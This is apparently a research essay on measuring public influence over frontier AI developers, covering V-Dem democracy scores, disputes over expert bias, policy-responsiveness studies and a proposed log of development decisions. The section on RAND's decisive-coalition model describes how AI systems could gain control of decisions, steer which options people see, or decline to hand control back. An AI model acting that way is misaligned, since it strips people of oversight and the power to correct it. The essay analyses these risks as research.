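The exponent lowers middling electoral scores, so that an E of 0.5 counts as 0.33. The last term raises the scores of countries that have both good elections and strong checks. A country with perfect elections and no checks would score only 0.25. For the United States in 2025, E was 0.74 and L was 0.75. The formula gives about 0.575, and V-Dem's published score, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.57.

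Four components are most relevant to who controls AI developers. The American scores are from V-Dem's annual review, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

| Component | What experts rate | US score for 2025 | Possible effect on AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | Whether the legislature and other oversight bodies would investigate the executive | 0.61, down from 0.86 | Whether anyone examines an executive order to a developer |
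| Judicial constraints | Whether the executive respects the constitution and obeys independent courts | 0.84, down from 0.90 | Whether winning in court against the government changes anything |
| Freedom of expression | Censorship, harassment of journalists, academic freedom and open discussion | 0.73, down from 0.94 in 2023 | Whether outsiders can learn about a decision and criticise it |
| Civil society participation | Whether people join independent groups and policymakers consult them | Part of a wider participation score of 0.64 | Whether advocacy groups get a hearing |

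The LDI leaves out civil society participation, which is arguably the closest of the four to public influence. It covers civil society mainly by measuring whether groups can organise without repression. V-Dem measures participation in a separate index, together with referendums and local self-government. The United States ranked 20th in the world on that index in 2025 and 51st on the LDI, so the choice of index greatly affects its ranking.

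### The American scores for 2025

V-Dem announced in March 2026 that the LDI for the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. The 24% drop moved the country from 20th to 51st place out of 179. The United States last scored so low in 1965. Of the 25,464 country-years V-Dem has scored, going back to 1789, only 36 saw a larger one-year fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

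The fall in the American score is more certain than the country's rank. V-Dem puts the score between 0.51 and 0.62, a range that should contain the true value about two times in three. Even 0.62 is well below the 2024 estimate. But many countries have similar scores, so with the other countries' scores held fixed, the United States could rank anywhere from about 42nd to 63rd.

Legislative constraints fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61, their lowest level in more than a century. Nord and colleagues say the component lost a third of its value, though the drop is 29%. They attribute the fall to a Republican-controlled Congress that gave up much of its power over spending and rarely checked the president. Congress passed 49 laws in 2025, almost all on minor matters, while President Trump signed 225 executive orders.

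Two indicators account for much of the decline. On the scale from 0 to 4, the rating for how likely Congress would be to investigate wrongdoing by the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. The rating for "executive oversight" fell further, from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues present both as measures of congressional oversight, but V-Dem's steering committee explains that the second covers oversight by bodies other than the legislature. Some of the fall in "legislative" constraints therefore probably reflects events inside the executive branch, such as Trump's dismissal of inspectors general at at least 17 agencies.

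In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data and call the American decline "the big story" of the year, but they consider some of the report's conclusions about the world overstated. The average LDI for all countries barely moved, from 0.374 to 0.372, and the change was not statistically significant in 175 of 179 countries. Democracy worldwide is back to its 1995 level if each country counts equally, but to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, largely because of declines in very large countries such as India.

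### When the 2026 midterms will enter the data

None of the fall in the US score came from the quality of elections. V-Dem rates matters such as fraud and voter intimidation only in years with a national election, so the 2025 scores reuse the ratings of the 2024 vote. These ratings weigh heavily in the electoral index, so reusing them limited how far the LDI could fall in 2025.

V-Dem's scores for 2026 will cover the November midterms. They should appear around March 2027, since V-Dem published the 2025 scores in March 2026. Staffan Lindberg, who leads the report, called the midterms "a critical test" and said a decline in the election indicators would lower the American score further. The Democrats' victory in both chambers is some evidence that the president's party did not control the result, but experts will also consider how officials and candidates behaved before and after the vote.

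Scores describe the situation on 31 December, and the new members of Congress take their seats in January 2027. Any inquiries they open will therefore first count in the scores for 2027, which should appear in early 2028. Even if legislative constraints recovered completely, to 0.86, and nothing else changed, the formula would raise the LDI for the United States only modestly, to about 0.62.

### Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit

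Other organisations recorded a much smaller decline in 2025. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*.

| Index | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

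Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, still classifies the United States as "free". The Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of the Economist Group, has called it a "flawed democracy" since 2016. All three indices moved in the same direction, though by different amounts, which makes it less likely that V-Dem's result is only a product of its method. One likely reason for the difference in size is that checks on the executive, which fell sharply, make up a large part of the LDI. The Economist Intelligence Unit also counts political participation and political culture, which an executive can't change as quickly.

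The agreement would be stronger evidence if the indices were independent, but all three rely at least partly on expert judgement, and their experts may read the same news and research.

### The dispute over expert bias

Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, examined indicators that don't depend on expert judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They gave two possible explanations for why expert ratings showed more decline. Leaders may have learned to undermine democracy in subtle ways that these indicators miss, or experts may have become stricter as media coverage of threats to democracy increased.

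V-Dem's statistical model can correct for an expert who has always been stricter than the others, but it would not detect the change if all the experts became stricter in the same few years, because the ratings would look the same as if the country had declined.

Several scholars replied that elections are only part of democracy and that a government can harass journalists or ignore courts without cancelling a vote. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng accept that more data on civil liberties might reveal a decline. But they ask why leaders who have weakened people's rights are not staying in power longer. They also point out that V-Dem itself separates factual variables from expert-coded ones and models errors only in the latter.

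Their argument is about the global average, and they say they are not disputing any particular country's rating. It therefore casts doubt more on claims of worldwide collapse than on the American score.

#### Are V-Dem's experts unusually pessimistic?

One reply, *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024), compared people who work for V-Dem with other political scientists. It used a survey of American academics by Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy. Of the 544 who answered questions about V-Dem, 44 had coded for it. For all 13 countries in the survey, respondents willing to code for V-Dem gave higher average ratings than those who were unwilling. This suggests that V-Dem does not attract unusual pessimists. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that political scientists in general may still have become too pessimistic.

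Another concern about the American score is partisan bias. In the same surveys, academics' ratings of how well the United States met 30 democratic standards had a correlation of about 0.8 with Democratic voters' ratings, and a much weaker one with Republicans'. Academics may judge a Republican president more harshly than a Democratic one, or they and Democratic voters may have noticed the same real problems. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. The surveys also don't show how V-Dem's own experts on the United States vote.

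#### The survey of 334 V-Dem experts

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far, an experiment using an optional survey added to V-Dem's 2024 round of ratings. The survey was completed by 334 experts, about a fifth of those taking part in the round. The researchers preregistered most of their analyses, publishing their plans in advance so that they could not choose a method for the answer it gave.

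Most of the experts (88%) believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who saw a steeper global decline also tended to see a steeper one in their own country. Little and Meng suspect that pessimism about the world affects how experts see their own country. The correlation could also arise because experts generalise from the country they know best to the rest of the world.

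To separate these explanations, the researchers randomly varied the order of the questions. About half the experts considered global democracy before describing the trend in their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If global pessimism affects local judgements, the first group should have been gloomier about their own countries. The researchers also asked whether local restaurants had improved, a question unrelated to politics. On the scale below, 0 means a substantial decline and 1 a substantial improvement.

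| Trend in the expert's country | Local questions first | Global question first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The difference was statistically significant for restaurants but not for democracy. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that thinking about global decline can make experts gloomier about local matters, though not about the subject they specialise in. They also compared the survey answers with changes in the experts' ratings between 2012 and 2023. For the indicators in the LDI, those changes were more strongly associated with an expert's view of the local trend (0.16) than of the global trend (0.09).

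These results make a large bias less likely but don't rule it out. The confidence interval for democracy includes a drop of 0.11, which would be a bigger effect than the one for restaurants. Reading one question before another is also much milder exposure than years of alarming news. Two of the researchers, John Gerring and Carl Henrik Knutsen, are principal investigators of V-Dem and have an interest in the outcome, although preregistration limits how much that could have affected the analysis. The survey took place before Trump returned to office, so it did not test how experts responded to his second term.

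Facts that anyone can check, such as the number of executive orders and the dismissals of inspectors general, give some support to the 2025 ratings of the United States. But raters still have to judge how serious these events were. For example, Congress may pass few laws because it has surrendered to the president or because its majority is narrow and divided.

### Democracy indices in AI research

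Researchers studying AI and democracy use these indices mostly as background. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites a count, based on V-Dem data, of 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2023. It then argues that rulers extended the vote partly because they needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers, which adds a historical case to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about automation. The count shows that democracy was already weakening in many countries, but it is not evidence that AI was a cause.

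*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, a pilot project by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, builds its own index, which scores 27 countries on how well protected they are against democratic erosion made worse by AI. It identifies five possible causes: economic inequality, a polluted information environment, divisions among elites, weak state capacity and political polarisation. The researchers convert 88 indicators of democratic health and 29 concerning AI to a common scale and average them. Denmark has the best score, at 86.2, and China the worst, at 28.6.

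All of the top ten countries are liberal democracies, but this is partly because about three-quarters of the index's indicators measure the health of democracy. The ranking also depends on the type of average. New Zealand comes 10th with an ordinary average, which lets a strong score make up for a weak one, but 19th with a geometric average, which penalises uneven scores. If one country scored 75 on all five causes and another scored 90 on four and 20 on the fifth, the second would lead by 76 to 75 on the ordinary average but trail by 67 to 75 on the geometric one. Snell and colleagues discuss this problem and describe the index as an early pilot.

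A more basic problem is that the pilot covers what AI might do to democracy but not what democratic institutions can do about AI. A country could be very well protected against AI-generated propaganda and still have no say in how OpenAI trains its next model.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) avoids this confusion by defining "Democratic AI" as systems whose development, alignment and governance were substantively influenced or directly controlled by democratic processes. Under that definition, a developer in a highly democratic country can still build undemocratic AI.

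No sound study appears to have tested whether a country's democracy score predicts how much influence its public has over frontier developers. Such a study would be hard to do because most of these developers are in the United States and China. Two countries are too few for a statistical comparison, and they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of democracy.

### From a national score to influence over AI

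In the United States, the LDI score fell while formal public powers over AI grew, which is a reason not to treat the index as a measure of influence over AI. The country scored 0.79 in 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, no American law dealt specifically with frontier models, and the company could decide what to train and when to release it without consulting anyone. The score dropped to 0.57 in 2025, the year California and New York enacted the first American laws aimed at frontier developers.

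The two developments can coexist because the LDI rates national institutions, and state legislatures passed these laws partly because Congress had not acted. The local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 are also decided below the national level, so voters in an Ohio city can block a data centre regardless of how experts rate Congress.

Much of the American decline also had little to do with AI. V-Dem's experts lowered their ratings for freedom from torture and political killings, and for academic freedom, among other things. Nord and colleagues connect these changes to events such as the deportation campaign, deaths in immigration custody and pressure on universities. A drop in any of these ratings would lower the LDI even if every AI company made its decisions exactly as before.

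Democracy indices also miss the influence of foreign regulators. Denmark had the world's highest LDI in 2025, at 0.88, and Hungary ranked 94th, at 0.32. Both belong to the European Union, so the European Commission has the same powers under the AI Act in both countries. Danes may have more say in how their own government votes in Brussels, but the 0.56 difference in scores does not reflect a similar difference in legal power over OpenAI or Anthropic. Citizens of a well-governed democracy outside the EU may have less power over these companies than Hungarians do.

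Even the component indices measure constraints on governments, not on companies. Experts thought in 2025 that Congress had become much less likely to investigate the executive, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI the following September. Legislators may be willing to confront a company even if they avoid confronting a president of their own party.

The components are more useful for judging the government's power over developers. If Congress investigates orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, and the executive obeys the courts, the public has some way to find out why officials acted and to correct them. A low score for legislative constraints is a reason to doubt that Congress will investigate. The American score for judicial constraints was still 0.84 at the end of 2025, which suggests that the courts' check on the executive was stronger.

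## Measuring public influence over decisions directly

To measure public influence directly, a researcher has to find out whose agreement a particular decision needed. The LDI can't supply this for AI companies, because it rates national governments. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, comes closer. It proposes tracking which groups of people and AI systems have the power to settle a decision. The report is concerned with people losing control to AI, but similar tracking can show whether anyone outside a company has a say in what it does.

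### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, whatever everyone else wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced the idea in his work on how groups turn individual preferences into a collective choice (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020, *Arrow's decisive coalitions*). A coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive as soon as any member left.

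Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (broadly, which groups can settle decisions), the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many members are people and how many are AI systems).

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority. Any three members can settle a matter, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. A group of four is decisive but not minimal, because it would still have a majority after losing a member. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over the seats.

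| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI systems hold two seats, people still have a majority, but they can decide without AI support only if all three agree. Once AI systems take a third seat, they can decide without any human support, and people can no longer decide anything on their own. The minimal size is three in every row, so a researcher who tracked only size would miss this change. The loss is also uneven, since the first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions even though people still hold four of the five seats.

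Replacing a person with an AI system combines two of the ways Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose control. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the committee abolished two seats, the remaining three people could form three minimal coalitions of two. The other is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. If the committee kept its five people and added two AI members, a majority would be four out of seven, and only five of the 35 minimal coalitions would be all-human.

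The remaining route is agenda control, in which AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide. If an AI system picked three out of twenty proposals for the original committee, the committee could not choose any of the other seventeen. A count of voters would not detect this influence, since all ten minimal coalitions would still be entirely human. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle mechanism, because people wouldn't know about the options that the AI had excluded.

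In social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, a procedure violates "non-imposition" if some options can't win however people vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies this test to control over AI systems. People can also limit the options by controlling the agenda, as the organisers of the Collective Constitutional AI experiment did when they removed some of the public's proposals before the count.

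Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Humans could still be in control in this state. For example, if five people must all agree on every choice, the only minimal coalition is all five. The terminal state is alarming if the coalition is small or consists of AI systems, so a researcher would need all three metrics to interpret it.

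The count alone also doesn't explain why such a state would be permanent. Boudreaux gives practical reasons: AI systems might not give control back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A committee could have little influence this year and still be able to recover it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing that ability by assessing whether an organisation still has the expertise and procedures to put people back in charge.

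### Applying the model to a company

The RAND model is about AI systems replacing human decision-makers, so applying it to a company run by people extends it. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025. On any matter that needs a simple majority of shareholders, he alone forms the only minimal coalition, which has a size of one. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a mathematical paper on combining people's beliefs, uses the standard term "dictator" for the sole member of a decisive coalition. The term describes the voting rule, not how Zuckerberg uses his votes. Shareholder votes at Meta therefore already match the formal description of the terminal state without any AI having a vote, although he could still sell his shares.

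At Anthropic, any four of the seven founders can direct the share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Ordinary shareholder votes therefore have 35 minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing four founders from seven. Control is less concentrated than at Meta, but none of these coalitions includes anyone from outside the founding group.

A coalition's composition is therefore more informative about public influence than its size. If a law required a regulator's consent to every release, every coalition able to release a model would include the regulator, and the same would be true of any independent body with an effective veto. The count would have to be done separately for each type of decision, since a regulator might have a veto over releases but not over training.

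Formal rules may also misrepresent who has power. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, warned that an analysis of the power given by rules is not a basis for predicting behaviour. Counting only OpenAI's directors in November 2023 would have missed the employees whose threat to leave brought Sam Altman back.

### Comparing public opinion with policy

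Political scientists use another method, called policy responsiveness. They collect many proposed policies, use surveys to find out what different groups thought of each one, and check which ones the government adopted. If adoption depends more on one group's support than on another's, the first group may have more influence.

The best-known study of this kind is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covered 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource. For each issue, Gilens and Page estimated support among Americans with middle incomes and among those at the 90th income percentile, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also recorded the positions of business groups and mass-membership organisations. They then estimated how much each group's support affected the chance of a policy being adopted, holding the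 others' support constant.

In this analysis, economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. People without influence can still often get what they want if they agree with those who have it. If legislators always obeyed the affluent, and the affluent agreed with the middle class on 90 proposals out of 100, the middle class would get its way on those 90 without having influenced any of them.

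This overlap is also the source of most criticism of the study, because when two groups want nearly the same things, it is hard to tell which one the government is following. Winship, in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, gives the correlation between the two groups' preferences as 0.78, where 1 would mean they were identical. He adds that neither group's preferences had much relation to whether policy changed.

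Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* examines how often the rich and the middle class each prevailed when they disagreed. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) quotes its finding that the two groups agree more than 90% of the time. When they disagreed, the rich won about 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, according to *No, capitalist liberal democracies*, an essay arguing that the United States is not an oligarchy. If they disagreed on a tenth of the 1,779 issues, there were about 178 such cases, few enough that chance alone could easily produce this split.

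Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. Gilens, in *Simulating representation*, replied among other things that he had recalculated the uncertainty of the estimates with 2,000 random draws from the data and got almost the same result. This recalculation addresses how precise the estimates are, but not whether they are biased.

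Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, raised a different objection. Two groups can both favour a policy even when their levels of support differ, as when 80% of one group and 65% of the other are in favour. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns found that even where levels of support differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens argued that such agreement is not enough. He pointed out that the groups disagreed on some important issues, such as the minimum wage. People who get what they want only because richer people want it too could lose it if richer people changed their minds.

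*How a Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research* (Enns, 2026) presents a criticism especially relevant to AI, with evidence that the preferences of people at the 90th income percentile can't stand in for those of the superrich. Someone at that percentile might be a dentist, who is unlikely to finance a super PAC. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, Enns agrees that the distinction matters for how influence would work. But he acknowledges in his paper that a proposal is more likely to become law when the affluent support it more than other groups do. The claim that average citizens have almost no influence is therefore much less secure than the claim that wealthier people have some advantage.

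### What a study of AI law would need

No published study appears to have applied this method to AI laws. Gilens and Page's data end in 2002, so they can't be reused. A new study would need four kinds of data:

- a list of proposals, including the ones that failed, drawn up without regard to their outcome
- a poll on each proposal, taken before the outcome and broken down by income
- the positions and spending of developers, investors and advocacy groups
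- a record of whether each proposal became law within a fixed period, and in what form

A shortage of proposals would make such a study difficult. To distinguish a group that wins 60% of disagreements from one that wins half, a researcher needs about 100 disagreements. If the groups disagreed on only a tenth of the proposals, the study would need about 1,000 proposals. Legislators have made far fewer about frontier models, and pollsters have asked about only some of those. A comparison between the public and AI companies might need fewer proposals, because the two probably disagree more often than middle-income and affluent voters do.

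Researchers would also need to account for amendments. New York passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, and then removed its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. A researcher who recorded only that the act became law would count this as a success for its supporters. Many voters, however, would have no settled opinion on a technical detail such as a threshold of 10^26 operations, and their answers could depend on how a pollster explained it.

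Even a very good study of this kind would measure only influence over legislation. A law may leave development decisions unchanged, for example if it requires a company to follow a safety framework that the company wrote. The researcher would have to examine separately whether the law changed what developers did.

### Dashboards of gradual disempowerment

Another approach is to watch for signs that AI is taking over the roles that give people influence. The online dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to collect indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, along with related news. Its stated concern is gradual disempowerment. Researchers are also working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people lose over time.

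The main difficulty is that people can use AI a great deal without losing influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online discussion, points out that many proposed measures don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If AI writes everyone's code, programmers may have lost control of their work, or they may be building things they could never have built before. Boudreaux told RAND that his own agency has in many ways grown because he can now write apps and simulations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), one research priority in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* is to distinguish helpful augmentation of people's abilities from harmful displacement of their influence.

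Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system's authority covers. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. These measure influence more directly than adoption rates do, but the override rate could fall either because people have stopped checking the recommendations or because the recommendations have improved.

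One way to tell these apart, suggested in the online discussion, is to deliberately give reviewers some bad recommendations. Suppose two offices each approve 98 out of 100 AI recommendations. An auditor then plants ten serious errors in each office's next batch. If one office catches nine and the other catches one, the second is probably rubber-stamping. One participant objected that the test mainly finds failures its designers expect. Reviewers might also spot an error but hesitate to act for fear of legal liability.

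*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for disempowerment in real conversations between people and AI assistants. Some users treated the assistant as an authority, or appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time in the feedback data, for uncertain reasons. The study covers effects on individuals, such as false beliefs, and not the public's influence over AI development. Someone might make every personal decision independently and still have no say in how the assistant's developer trains its next model.

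#### PowerBench

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI models help users gain power or take it from others. They sent 576 requests about shifting power to 24 American and Chinese models. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power without any gain to the user, and 23.6% of requests to take power from others for the user. The refusal rate for this last group rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a society.

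These rates could help researchers find safeguards that favour some users over others. In tests that varied nationality, for example, the models were more likely to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. But PowerBench doesn't measure public influence over developers. A model could refuse every request to take power from a society while its developer alone decided when to release it. The test also ends with the model's reply, so it doesn't measure whether anyone used the advice or gained power from it.

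### A log of development decisions

Researchers could start measuring public influence more directly now by keeping a log of development decisions. For each decision, they would record who was informed, who could object, who did, and what changed. Recording what changed applies the counterfactual test, in line with the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power as the ability to make others act differently than they would have. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents his definition alongside later ones. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options from being considered, so the log should also list the options under consideration. The philosopher Philip Pettit was concerned with the mere capacity to interfere arbitrarily, which is a reason to record who could have objected even when nobody did.

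The events of 2026 provide two sample entries:

| | Anthropic: keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available, June 2026 | OpenAI: releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Options known to outsiders | Full access, no access for foreign nationals, or no access for anyone | Release or shelve |
| Who was informed | Anthropic and federal officials; the public after the order | OpenAI; the public after the decision. Advance notice to officials is unknown |
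| Who could object | The Commerce Department, with binding force; Anthropic, by disputing the order | OpenAI's staff; the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, with binding force; possibly the federal government |
| Who did | The government objected to foreign access; Anthropic disputed its reasons | No outside objection is known, and the committee's role is unclear |
| What changed | Anthropic disabled both models for all customers; the government relaxed its controls 18 days later | OpenAI shelved the model, citing its own test results |
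| Outside influence | Binding, by the executive; none known by Congress or citizens | None shown |
| Confidence | High, because Anthropic opposed the order | Low, because the evidence comes mainly from OpenAI |

An entry of "none shown" doesn't establish that there was none, since OpenAI may have expected officials to intervene and has little reason to reveal that. Two researchers should therefore rate each entry independently and publish their disagreements. A lack of objections is also ambiguous, because outsiders may have agreed with the decision, not known about it or thought it pointless to object. The entries on who was informed and who could object help distinguish these cases.

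With enough entries, researchers could calculate how often outsiders learned of a decision in time, how often they could block it and how often they changed it. They should report these rates separately for training, safeguards and releases. Otherwise, ten successful complaints about a chatbot's tone could hide the fact that outsiders had no influence over training runs. The entries on who could object would also supply data for Moon and Boudreaux's metrics, and researchers could see whether the groups able to settle each type of decision were shrinking.

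Secret decisions are the biggest problem for the log. Suppose a company makes 100 development decisions in a year, ten become public, and outsiders changed three of those ten. The log would show that outsiders changed 30% of decisions, but if they changed none of the secret ones, the true figure would be 3%. Disputes attract journalists, so a log based on public cases probably exaggerates influence in this way. It could also miss influence that officials exercise in private, like the threat President Trump says he made to the head of an AI company.

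Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing in advance which decisions to log, such as every release, every change to a safety framework and every training run above 10^26 operations. They could start with releases and material framework changes, which large developers already have to disclose under California's SB 53. For training runs and pauses, they would need the companies' help. A developer could number each decision when it is made, let an outside evaluator check the full list, and publish the details once they were no longer sensitive. Readers would then at least know how many entries were missing. The log would still omit runs that a company considered and dropped before assigning a number.
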